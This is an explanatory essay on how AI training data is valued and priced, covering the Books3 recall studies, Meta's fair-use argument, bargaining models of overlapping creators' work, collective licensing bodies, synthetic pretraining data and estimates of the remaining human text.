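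Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, but they can sometimes find a natural experiment. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj tested whether models could fill in missing names in short passages from 12,916 books, some of which were in a pirated collection called Books3. They used the pattern of publication years in Books3 to separate the effect of inclusion from other differences that could distort a direct comparison, such as how much people discuss a book online.

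*Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag's critique of the study, gives the main estimates. Inclusion in Books3 improved accuracy by about 21–23% relative to the baseline for GPT models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The effects were stronger for less popular books, probably because the rest of the corpus contained fewer reviews and summaries of them. Training on a book can evidently improve a model's recall of that book. But naming a character is a poor proxy for general performance, and the study does not show that a model trained without the books would be worse at other tasks.

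Other measures would rank the books differently. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff. Paying for memorised text would strongly favour J. K. Rowling, but paying for the effect of adding a book to the corpus might favour Kadrey, because a model can learn about Harry Potter from many other pages.

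### Meta's argument about a single book

In an April 2025 brief in the Kadrey case, Meta (2025) described one book's contribution to a model's performance as "infinitesimally small and negligible". Its expert put the figure at less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks. Meta concluded that the plaintiffs' books had no significant economic value as training data and that no market for licensing them could form. In its *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the court ruled that Meta's copying was fair use on the evidence presented.

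Books in general may be valuable even though Meta is probably right that a single book is worth almost nothing. Suppose a developer already has 100 billion tokens and 9,900 contributors supply another billion each, for a total of 10 trillion. Under the 2022 scaling law, the contributors together lower the loss by 0.22. Each has a leave-one-out value of 0.0000023, and these values add up to only 0.023, about a tenth of the group's contribution. The Shapley value divides the full 0.22 equally, giving each contributor 0.000022.

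Overlap causes the gap between the two methods, but Meta's inference would fail even without overlap, because thousands of tiny contributions can add up to a large one. The whole group would be worth almost nothing only if the developer had a cheap replacement for all of the group's text at once. Only a test that removes the whole group can establish that, and Meta's own tests on books gave mixed results. Meta's plans suggest it saw some value in the wider group. According to the authors' filing, a June 2024 strategy document set a goal of licensing 10–20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta responded that its recent licensing efforts concerned relatively small amounts of data that it could not get otherwise.

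Meta had a better argument about the cost of making deals. It said that authors usually keep the relevant rights, so licensing books could take hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations. If a book is worth $20 to a developer and a negotiation costs $500, no author will get a deal, even if the books are worth millions in total. The authors answered that publishers can collect their authors' consent and sell collective licences. In the same example, a publisher with 10,000 books would be negotiating over $200,000. Meta replied that such deals would still supply far too little text to train a model. The publisher's books could still be valuable even if, for that reason, licensing could not replace the whole corpus.

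### What a measured share can settle

A removal test can help a group of contributors negotiate a total price with a developer, because it checks the developer's claim that it could do without their data. In the bargaining formula, the test provides evidence about the gap between *V*, the model's value with the data, and *b*, the developer's outside option. Once the group and the developer agree on a price, the group's members can use Shapley values to divide the money.

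To turn either measurement into a price, someone still has to convert a change in loss or benchmark scores into money, and the law may allow the developer to use the data without paying. Shapley values for data also usually leave out the developer, although there would be no model without one. If the developer counts as a third party in the example of the two identical archives, its Shapley value is two-thirds and each archive's is one-sixth. The archives may get even less in practice, because the developer needs only one of them and can make them compete on price.

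The parties also have to agree on which benchmark to use and whether to test single books, publishers or all fiction, because these choices can determine the answer. Developers have an advantage because they hold the corpus and can run many tests in private. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. Contributors could reduce that risk by insisting that the contract name the method, the benchmark and the groups of works to be tested before anyone runs the test.

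## Why overlapping work lowers the price of everyone's data

Even when a contributor's work is valued accurately, its price also depends on what similar contributors sell. If two newspapers report the same council meeting, a developer that licenses one report gets most of the information in the other. The first newspaper's deal therefore lowers what the second can charge, even though the second had no part in it. This is the reasoning behind the erosion claim's second premise, that contributors with overlapping data get low prices when they bargain one by one.

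### How one person's sale exposes another

The theory comes from research on personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from its users to predict their preferences or behaviour. The paper uses "leaked information" to mean what the platform learns about a user, and measures it by how much the platform's average squared prediction error falls. Some of this information comes from other people's data, because similar people behave alike.

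Acemoglu and colleagues' main example has two users, and the platform values full information about each at 1. If the first user values her privacy at 0.5, the second values hers at 2, and their data has a correlation of 0.9, then the first user's sale removes 81% (0.9 squared) of the platform's uncertainty about the second. The second user has only 19% of her privacy left to protect, so she will sell for 0.38. Her sale exposes the first user in the same way, so the first user accepts 0.095. The platform pays 0.475 for information worth 2, while the users lose privacy they value at 2.5. Both prices approach zero as the correlation approaches 1, so a low price is poor evidence that people care little about their privacy.

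At these prices, both users could also refuse to sell. If the first user sold alone, she would give up privacy worth 0.5 for a payment of 0.095. In the model, the platform is assumed to get whichever stable outcome it prefers. Even without that assumption, it could end this joint refusal by offering the first user her full 0.5. Once she sold, the second user would have little privacy left to protect.

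*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) reached a similar result for a firm that buys data from consumers and resells it to a producer. The firm has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own disclosure does to her, not for what other people's data reveals about her. As the number of consumers grows, the gap between the data's value and its price widens, until the firm captures nearly all the value. The firm may also profit from adding the same random error to everyone's data. The error makes the data less useful to the producer, but it also makes consumers' reports more alike and therefore much cheaper to buy. According to *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021), a platform does not have to be large to exploit leaks of this kind.

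Overlap lowers the price of published work for a different reason. A user sells her personal data cheaply because she has little privacy left to protect. A published article contains no secret to protect, but a buyer offers less for it if they already have the information. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. This would not work for newspapers, because a report of the council meeting that left out everything in the other reports would be nearly worthless.

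### Signals, precision and correlation

The January 2026 draft of *Market Design for AI*, by Maryam Farboodi, Negin Golrezaei and Sepehr Shahshahani, applies this theory to creative work. In their model, a question that users ask an AI has a best answer, X, and each creator's work is a signal equal to X plus an error. The signal's precision is one divided by the variance of that error, so better work has higher precision. The errors of any two creators have correlation ρ, since creators share conventions and prejudices. A single AI firm buys the signals and combines them into the best estimate of X it can make. The firm earns more when its estimate is more precise.

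If N creators each supply a signal with a precision of 1, the firm's estimate has a precision of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, half of the variance in each creator's error comes from an error that all creators share. Buying more signals averages out the individual errors but not the shared one.

| Creators | Precision with no overlap | Precision at ρ = 0.5 | Added by the last creator at ρ = 0.5 |
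|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 11 | 1.83 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.000002 |

Precision cannot exceed 2, however many creators contribute. If one of ten creators leaves, the firm loses 1% of its precision, but if all ten leave, it loses all of it. Even a very large strike may achieve little. When 990 of 1,000 creators withdraw, precision falls by only 9%, because the remaining ten supply most of what the thousand have in common. A group therefore needs to include nearly everyone who could replace its members.

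The ceiling of 2 depends on all creators overlapping equally. If the eleventh creator's errors were unrelated to those of the other ten, she would add 1 instead of 0.015, or 66 times as much. A real corpus is also used to answer millions of questions, and only a few people have written about some of them. *Market Design for AI* does not estimate ρ for any real body of work, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

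### What a single buyer pays

The AI firm in the model sets a price for each unit of precision, and creators then decide how good to make their work. Quality becomes steadily more expensive to improve: work with precision k costs its creator (c/2)k², where c is a constant. A creator offered a price p will choose k = p/c. If all creators are alike, the firm makes the most profit by setting

p = 1 / (2(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

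With ten creators, the price is 0.5 if their work does not overlap (ρ = 0), 0.091 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.055 if ρ is 0.9. Creators also put less into their work when the price is lower, so a rise in ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts their total income by a factor of 30.

The draft compares this outcome with the social optimum, which maximises the value of the AI's output minus the cost of creating the work. If the firm can take work for free, creators in the model produce nothing. If creators have full property rights and can make deals at no cost, the AI's output still has only half the socially optimal precision. To get better work, the firm has to pay more for every unit it buys, including units it could have had at the lower price, so it stops short of the optimum.

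The January draft attributes this shortfall partly to the firm's power over prices and partly to overlap, but its formulas give exactly one half at every level of overlap (ρ), including zero. The July 2026 version of *Market Design for AI*, which added Yan Dai as an author, corrects the explanation. The firm's power causes the shortfall, and overlap determines which creators bear most of it.

Overlap lowers prices largely because extra effort on redundant work has little value to anyone. With ten creators and no overlap, a price of 1 would bring about the socially optimal output. When overlap (ρ) is 0.5, the price needed falls to 0.18, and the firm pays half of that, 0.091. Overlap therefore reduces the price by a factor of 5.5, and the firm's power reduces it by a further factor of 2. Curbing the firm's power could reverse only the second reduction.

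These prices apply to work that creators haven't made yet, so the firm has to pay enough to get them to make it. For finished work, a firm that bargains with the ten creators separately has to pay each no more than the marginal contribution of 0.018, which comes to a tenth of what their combined work is worth. The archives and back catalogues that developers want for pretraining are finished work, so their owners may have less bargaining power than the model's price formula implies.

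### Original work

Both versions also cover creators who differ in originality. In this part of the model, every creator shares a common error, such as a literary convention or a widespread prejudice, to some degree, β. This degree is near zero for original creators and high for those who follow the crowd. Effort reduces only a creator's personal error.

In the July version, when the firm sets prices, original creators put in about half of the socially optimal effort, while members of a large, uniform crowd put in about 79%. Farboodi and her co-authors call this the "originality penalty". Each extra unit of an original creator's effort is worth the same to the firm, so the firm can buy less at a lower price without the remaining units becoming more valuable. In the crowd, the first report of an event is valuable, but the hundredth adds almost nothing. The socially optimal effort per member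 is therefore small, and halving it would lose the firm too much of the shared information.

The firm can still pay original creators more than the crowd, despite the penalty. Suppose one original creator has a β of 0, 100 others have a β of 1, and the model's remaining constants are 1. At the social optimum, the original creator's effort is 1 and each of the others' is 0.04. The firm's prices reduce these to 0.5 and 0.03. The original creator's effort falls by a larger proportion, but she still earns 16 times as much per unit of effort as each of the others, and about 270 times as much in total.

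The January draft also conjectured that, in the long run, average creators would set the market price, that this price would be too low for original creators, and that the AI would get worse once they left. The July version proves parts of this. It assumes that ordinary creators rely more on AI as it improves, which makes their work more alike. If ordinary creators are the only ones left, the AI's precision has a ceiling however much they produce. With the other constants set to 1, that ceiling is 1 if ordinary creators ignore the AI, and 0.62 if the variance of their common error grows one for one with the AI's precision. The result resembles model collapse, in which successive generations of models get worse because they are trained on model output, but here people supply all the new work.

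The proof assumes that original creators leave. Whether they would depends on what else they could earn, which the model does not work out. The paper does show that the price may stay low even when original work is scarce. Once additional ordinary work is nearly worthless to the firm, a uniform price cannot exceed the value of original work multiplied by the share of sellers who produce it. If one seller in ten is original, the firm can pay each seller no more than a tenth of what original work is worth to it, because it pays ten people for one useful contribution.

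This result holds only if the firm pays everyone the same price and considers only its immediate profit. The authors concede that a firm able to recognise original work could keep paying well for it, and its creators would then stay. Developers already do this to some extent when they license selected archives or hire experts. The threat to original work is more plausible where developers buy in bulk from aggregators and cannot easily check who wrote what.

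### Several buyers, and sales to readers

If several AI firms compete for creators' work, they should bid up its price. In the example with ten creators and a ρ of 0.5, competition could raise the price from 0.091 towards 0.18, but not back to 1. Creators can also sell the same finished work to several firms, since one firm's use does not prevent another's. If five firms each have nine of the ten works, the tenth adds 0.018 for each firm, or 0.09 in total. But the ten works together are then worth 9.1 to the five firms, so the tenth creator's share of the total is no larger than with one firm.

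Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms does not fix low prices for personal data and may leave people worse off. The July version of *Market Design for AI* suggests that two AI firms competing for customers who dislike switching would give extra weight to near-term profits. Such firms might pay more for the data they need now, but they would have less reason to keep original creators in business for later.

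Overlap is also a problem for aggregators. *Too Much Data* concerns individuals, but *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) proves that a buyer gains less from one platform's data if it already has another's. Where a few sellers face many buyers, the sellers may be able to set prices, as in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026), but each must still consider the others' prices. A sole seller has more freedom, but its power is limited because buyers can choose how to combine the data they buy with their own. According to *Selling Training Data* (2026), this makes it harder to charge different buyers different prices.

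The January draft assumes that creators cannot sell directly to readers, though its authors plan to relax this assumption. A novelist with a paying audience can turn down a low offer from an AI firm, so the assumption makes such creators look weaker than they are. But AI products may also take away that audience. The July version cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted traffic from the publishers whose content they summarised. Each sale of training data can therefore hurt other creators in two ways, because the firm needs their work less and its product competes more strongly for their readers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* argues that payment can make this competition worse, perhaps because it keeps creators supplying a platform while the platform's AI takes over more of their sales.

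### One seller for all creators

Both versions of *Market Design for AI* propose an intermediary that would sell all creators' work together. It would resemble ASCAP and BMI, which license music for songwriters and publishers. Those organisations mainly spare their members and customers many separate negotiations. The intermediary would also have to counter the AI firm's power over prices.

In the July version, the body charges a two-part tariff, which is a price per unit of effort plus a fixed sum. The unit price gives creators a reason to do the socially optimal amount of work, and the fixed sum divides the gains, because neither part can do both. For the 100 creators with a β of 1, the right unit price is only 0.04 because their work overlaps heavily. If a unit of precision is worth $1 million to the firm, the unit payments come to $160,000, although the AI's output is worth $800,000.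 To split the gains equally, the firm has to pay a further $280,000 as the fixed sum. If the work were entirely original, the correct unit payments would equal the whole value of the output, and the body would have to refund part of them or the firm would refuse the deal.

The creators' gain depends mostly on whether the firm could still buy from them one by one. The table applies the July model to the same 100 creators, assuming the body costs nothing to run and bargains for an equal split.

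| How the creators sell | Value of the AI's output | Firm's profit | Creators' income after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, at the firm's price | $753,000 | $660,000 | $46,000 |
| Together, with no separate deals possible | $800,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Together, but the firm could return to separate deals | $800,000 | $667,000 | $53,000 |

A single seller multiplies the creators' income by nearly eight if it is the firm's only source, but raises it by only about 15% if the firm can fall back on separate deals. Better incentives add only about $13,000 to the total gains, so the rest of the creators' extra income comes out of the firm's profit. The firm will not give that up while it has a cheaper alternative.

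The body also has to divide the money among its members. The July version bases each creator's share on what their effort adds as everyone's effort rises together from zero, a relative of the Shapley value. The January draft proposed a "diversity bonus" instead:

payment = (1 − τ)R + γσC

R is the revenue from the AI firm's use of a creator's work, and τ is a levy on that revenue. The bonus depends on the work's originality score, σ, and on what it cost to make, C. The body can raise the weight γ if it fears losing original creators. In effect, the formula taxes popular but repetitive work to support original work.

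Members might vote to abolish the bonus. Suppose 90 ordinary members each earn $100 from use and ten original members each earn $50. A 10% levy raises $950, enough to pay each original member a bonus of $95. Abolishing the scheme would give each of the 90 an extra $10 and cost each of the ten $90, so abolition would pass 90 to 10 if members voted in their immediate interest. One option in the January draft is to give more votes to members whose work is unusual or has long-term value. The people who score originality would then influence both the payments and the votes, and members would have good reason to dispute the scores.

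The July version avoids many of these difficulties by assuming that a regulated body knows every creator's originality, costs and potential earnings elsewhere. It describes this assumption as a benchmark that is unlikely to hold in practice. Creators could gain by overstating their originality or what they could earn elsewhere. Prices may also become harder to set. For now the body can look at what readers pay for similar work, but if AI firms become the main customers for new writing, it will have no separate market to consult.

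The authors also leave open whether the law would have to require creators to join. In the example with 1,000 creators and a ρ of 0.5, a firm that buys from just ten outsiders gets 91% of the precision it could get from everyone, so a few people who sell separately can undermine the other 990's threat to withhold their work. Voluntary membership may also fail because creators with irreplaceable work may do better alone. Joint selling would probably need an exemption from competition law too, and Vincent and colleagues have asked governments for such safe harbours.

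## How far synthetic data replaces human text

Even if one organisation sold every creator's work, a developer could still generate its own text. According to the erosion claim's third premise, substitution, this synthetic data raises the value of the model a developer can build without a deal. But it may also raise the value of the model the developer can build with one. Contributors lose bargaining power only if synthetic data adds more value to the model built without their work.

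### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, like gas and coal for heating a house, and complements if it makes the other more valuable, like ovens and flour in a bakery. The table applies these definitions to the united sellers from the first example, who have no other buyer and get half of the value a deal adds.

| Situation | Model's value with the sellers' text | Model's value without it | Added by a deal | Sellers' total |
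|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Synthetic data as a substitute | 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Synthetic data as a complement | 130 | 50 | 80 | 40 |

Synthetic data improves the model in both cases, so a rise in benchmark scores doesn't by itself mean that contributors have lost power. We also need to know how well the developer would do with synthetic data but without the contributors' text.

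How far synthetic data can replace human text depends partly on what text the developer already has. A developer with a copy of an author's book can keep rewriting it after talks with the author fail, unless a court stops it. It can't do the same with a hospital's case notes if it has never had access to them.

### How developers make synthetic data

In rephrasing, a developer asks a model to rewrite a human-written web page in a chosen style, removes obvious failures and adds the rest to the corpus. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) gives an example about California's electricity in 2019. In the original sentence, the state generated about 285 TWh, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. In the rephrased version, its grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours and solar supplied close to 20%. The model changed the wording but took every fact from the original page.

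A small model can do this work because it only has to reformat existing text. Tramel, who works for the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that a model with 3 billion parameters running on 2026 chips can write a billion tokens (roughly 10,000 books' worth of text) for between $0.75 and $3.70.

To make textbook-style data, a developer gives a model a topic or an outline, and the model writes a lesson without a source document. The immediate human input is only a list of topics, but the model learned its facts from human text. If the model writing the lessons is more capable than the one being trained on them, the lessons also pass on some of its abilities. Microsoft AI (2026) rejected this shortcut for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Microsoft's earlier Phi models made the textbook method well known. In 2023, the company trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1 on about 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered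 web data and about 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of a standard set of short programming problems, a score that rivalled those of models ten times its size.

The textbook method is hard to extend to everything a model should know, because somebody has to think of the topics. Tramel notes that models trained this way lack abilities that users take for granted. The generator can also produce confident-sounding errors, since it has no source document to work from.

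Developers can avoid that problem when a program can check the answer. For example, a model might translate a human-written Python function into C++. The developer can then run both versions and keep the translation only if the outputs match. In another method, a model describes the problem that existing code solves and writes a new solution from the description alone. The developer keeps the pair if the new solution matches the original. Both methods need human programs and a reliable check. Developers also pay experts to write tasks of this kind.

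Self-play needs even fewer human examples, because the model sets the problems as well as solving them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017, starting from only the rules. Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with language models in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model invented short programs, then predicted a program's output, found an input that produces a given output, or reconstructed a program from examples of what it did. Running the code showed whether each answer was right. The model earned a reward for setting a problem only if it could solve that problem sometimes but not always, which kept the problems from being too easy or too hard.

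The model saw no human-written problems or solutions during self-play training, yet it did better on coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But it had already been pretrained on human text. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, mostly amplifies patterns it learned in pretraining. Self-play can therefore take bargaining power away from people who write practice problems without taking it from people whose text is used in pretraining.

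### Meta's comparison of mixtures

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tests how much web text a developer can replace with rephrased or textbook-style text. The researchers, working largely at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using over 100,000 GPU-hours.

The human text was an unfiltered sample of English pages from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote some of these pages, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbooks on topics drawn from the same archive, in chapters of about 450 tokens. For each kind of synthetic text, the researchers trained models on web pages alone, on synthetic text alone, and on mixtures one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They measured the models' loss on human-written English from 14 fields,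 excluding code and mathematics, and on Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text alone | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5–10 times less training at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased, one-third web | About as good as one-third rephrased, but slightly worse for larger models |
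| Textbook-style text alone | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage for larger models |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse |

Some of these results are extrapolations. Kang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their smaller runs and extended them to 8 trillion tokens and to models with 400 billion parameters. The fitted curves predicted the loss of their 200-billion-token runs to within 0.41% on average, but 8 trillion tokens is 40 times as many as in their largest runs.

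How well rephrased text substitutes for web pages depends on how much it replaces. A developer could cut web pages from two-thirds of its training mixture to one-third with almost no loss, but removing the remaining third eliminated the whole speed-up. A strike by half of the people who write web pages might therefore do little damage, whereas a strike by nearly all of them would do a lot.

It is not entirely clear why the mixtures did better. Some words common in the test material were rare or missing in the training sets, which raised loss. Common Crawl covered the widest vocabulary and was the most similar to the test material, but training on it alone did not give the best results. A plausible explanation is that raw pages supply variety, while rewriting makes their information easier to learn.

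The speed-up greatly reduces the amount of human text a developer needs. Suppose training a model to a certain loss takes 600 billion tokens of web text. With the one-third mixture, it would take 60–120 billion tokens in total, of which 40–80 billion would be web pages and the rest rewrites of other pages.

The effect on a group's threat to withdraw is smaller. Under the 2022 scaling law, removing 30% of a 10-trillion-token corpus raises loss by about 0.009. If mixing in rephrased text made the corpus as effective as one five to ten times larger, the same withdrawal would raise loss by about 0.005. This estimate assumes that the speed-up applies equally at every size and that the developer also loses the rewrites of the withdrawn pages. If the developer could keep those rewrites, loss would rise less.

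None of these experiments shows how a developer would fare without human text, because even the models trained only on rephrased text used rewritten versions of pages by people.

### BeyondWeb and the question of quality

BeyondWeb is a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the company reported that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture to match 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The mixture was 60% web text and 40% synthetic text.

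That figure lies within the range of 5–10 from the Meta study by Kang and colleagues, but that study measured how well a model predicts human writing, while DatologyAI measured average accuracy on 14 benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. Clear explanations and question-and-answer text probably help more with benchmark questions than with predicting human writing such as forum posts.

Part of the 7.7-fold gain also came from choosing better pages, because DatologyAI rewrote pages from a carefully selected corpus and compared the results with a web corpus that had gone through little selection. Its comparison with Nemotron-Synth is fairer because NVIDIA made that corpus by rephrasing high-quality pages. BeyondWeb needed 66.2 billion tokens to match the performance of 180 billion tokens from a mixture containing Nemotron-Synth, a 2.7-fold speed-up.

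Variety in the rewriting may explain some of the remaining gain. Kang and colleagues used one style of rephrasing at a time. DatologyAI used many, and found that the benefit of a single style levelled off during long training runs while the benefit of several styles continued. DatologyAI also saw only marginal gains from generators above 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that generators much larger than 8 billion did not necessarily write better training data.

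The detailed scores give some idea of which skills benefit. The table compares four versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Cosmopedia is a public collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories.

| Accuracy (%) | Web text alone | Web and Cosmopedia | Web and question-and-answer rephrasing | Web and BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions | 55.9 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 70.7 |
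| High-school reading comprehension | 35.4 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Academic knowledge in many subjects | 31.5 | 32.8 | 32.7 | 35.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.7 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 57.4 |

Cosmopedia raised the science score by about 7 points but did not improve reading comprehension. Every synthetic mixture raised the academic knowledge score much less than BeyondWeb raised the science score, perhaps because rewriting cannot add facts that the source pages lack. The comparison somewhat understates Cosmopedia's value because it has only about 27 billion tokens, so the researchers had to repeat it around 15 times.

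DatologyAI also tested whether textbook-style data works by transferring a large model's knowledge. Training on a model's summaries of web pages gave almost the same accuracy as training on Cosmopedia (46.7% compared with 47.1%, as quoted by Tramel). Much of the benefit may therefore come from packing more information into each token. That would help the owners of informative pages but hurt people who mainly explain well-known facts clearly, since a cheap model can do that.

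### Trillion-token corpora and models with almost no raw web text

Developers now rephrase text on a very large scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Tramel estimates that generating the synthetic tokens took about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. According to DatologyAI, the developers of GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5 all reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it.

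Textbook-style data has grown more slowly. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model Microsoft released in December 2024, was trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which made up roughly 40% of its training mixture. It outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But Microsoft had trained an earlier model, Phi-1.5, mostly on synthetic text and then added web text back for later versions, which suggests that synthetic textbooks were not enough for a general-purpose model.

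The French company Pleias went further towards wholly synthetic training in November 2025. It generated a corpus from more than 50,000 Wikipedia articles and used it to train Baguettotron, a model with 321 million parameters. The articles are a tiny fraction of the human text in an ordinary corpus, so small models may need very little human writing. But Wikipedia's contributors gain no bargaining power from this, because their licence lets anyone reuse the articles.

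As of February 2026, Tramel judged that synthetic data multiplies the value of real data but does not replace it "(yet)", which fits the evidence on rephrasing. The case for replacement is stronger for mathematics and programming. Tramel reports that rewriting existing code raised scores on a programming benchmark by 17 percentage points more than only filtering it. In another experiment, researchers devoted a fifth of a trillion-token corpus to reasoning data, most of it on mathematics and science. Coding accuracy rose from 41% to 50%, and after reinforcement learning the model scored 32% on a harder coding test, compared with 13% for a model without the early reasoning data.

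| Kind of synthetic data | Human text it can replace | Human text it makes more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | Other accounts of the same facts | Accurate pages with facts found nowhere else |
| Textbook-style text | Introductory explanations and exercises | Varied writing and material on rare subjects |
| Problems a program can check | Worked solutions in mathematics and code | Unusual real problems and good software tests |

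No program can check whether a novel is moving or whether a lawyer's advice was wise. A model can imitate such work, but the developer still needs people to judge which attempts are good. Novelists and lawyers may therefore keep some bargaining power that people who write programming exercises have lost, although that power also depends on how many others can do similar work.

### Stretching a fixed stock of text

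Rewriting is partly a better way of repeating data, presenting the same facts in new words. The benefit of plain repetition fades after a few passes. Tramel puts the limit at only about two passes for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nearly all leading models are now of this type. Kimi K2's developers found that training once on each of ten rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

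In another study that Tramel cites, researchers had a model turn documents into timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results matched a 405-billion-parameter model at recalling obscure facts. The benefit depends on how the text is generated. When DatologyAI limited the supply of web text, training on a model's continuations of existing pages gave an average accuracy of 46.2%, only a little better than repeating the pages, while training on BeyondWeb's rewrites gave 50.4%.

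Stretching text this way can make a good archive more valuable. Suppose a publisher owns 0.5 trillion tokens of a 17-trillion-token corpus, or about 3%. If the developer adds ten rewrites of the whole archive, the archive and its rewrites make up a quarter of the enlarged corpus. DatologyAI found that rewriting high-quality pages works better than rewriting poor ones, so a developer has a reason to rewrite the best archives. A publisher that has not yet handed over its archive can ask for a higher price, or for a separate rewriting fee, unless it has already sold unlimited training rights.

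The same technique hurts a publisher whose work overlaps with someone else's. In the earlier example of two newspapers that report the same council meeting, a developer could license one report and rewrite it in ten ways. The different wording of the second report would then be worth very little, and the second newspaper could charge only for facts that the first had missed.

### Authorship after rewriting

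A contributor who wants payment has to show that a developer used their work, and rewriting removes much of the evidence. The new sentence about California's electricity doesn't identify the original's author or the site that published it. Searching the finished corpus for the author's exact words would find nothing, and a model trained only on the rewrite could not reproduce the original the way Llama 3.1 can reproduce parts of Harry Potter. Tests based on distinctive facts could still work, because a rewritten novel keeps its characters' names and a rewritten encyclopedia entry might repeat an unusual mistake from the original.

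Rewriting also weakens an author's legal claim to the text, because copyright generally protects wording but not facts. The author can still object to the copy the developer had to make to rewrite the original, but proving that copy existed may require the developer's internal records.

Keeping those records would be easy for rephrased pages. The software has the original page when it sends it to the generator, so it could store the web address with the result. Textbook-style text has no single source to record. If a developer trains another model on that text and uses that model to write more, the connection to any particular author weakens further.

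### How much human text is left

Estimates of how much human text remains differ mainly because researchers count different things. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on the equivalent of all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

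Tramel's rough estimates from February 2026 are much lower. Tramel puts usable text from the scraped and filtered web at about 15 trillion tokens. Social sites and forums that require a licence might add 1–2 trillion, and publishers of news, books and academic work 0.1–1 trillion. Medical, legal and other proprietary text is very limited. The total of 16–18 trillion is not far above the more than 10 trillion tokens of text that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra.

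The lower estimate depends on strict filtering. The unfiltered web archive that Mohri and colleagues considered has 240 trillion tokens, and large models may eventually be able to use it. Developers are therefore running short of good text that is free to collect, but they still have plenty of mediocre text. Neither estimate measures how much text a given developer has yet to use, which would require a list of what is already in its corpus.

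By Tramel's figures, publishers hold at most about 6% of the usable text, so they cannot expect a high price for quantity alone. They also cannot expect much for well-written versions of known facts, because rewriting is so cheap. They can instead sell accuracy, new information and access to material that developers have not already copied.

### OpenAI's falling loss in 2026

If synthetic data were overcoming the shortage of text, pretraining loss should keep falling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and hoped that developers would use such figures to agree on safety standards. The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss in scaling laws. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still)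 not plateauing*).

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance, and the later model about 47%.

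Most of the improvement came suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's calculation shows that synthetic data caused the change. The chart gives each model's date and loss but not the size of its corpus, the share of synthetic text or the computation used. Raschka would like to see the results plotted against computation, and mentions the proportion of code in the training mixture as one possible source of gains. More code, whether human or synthetic, would help a model predict code.

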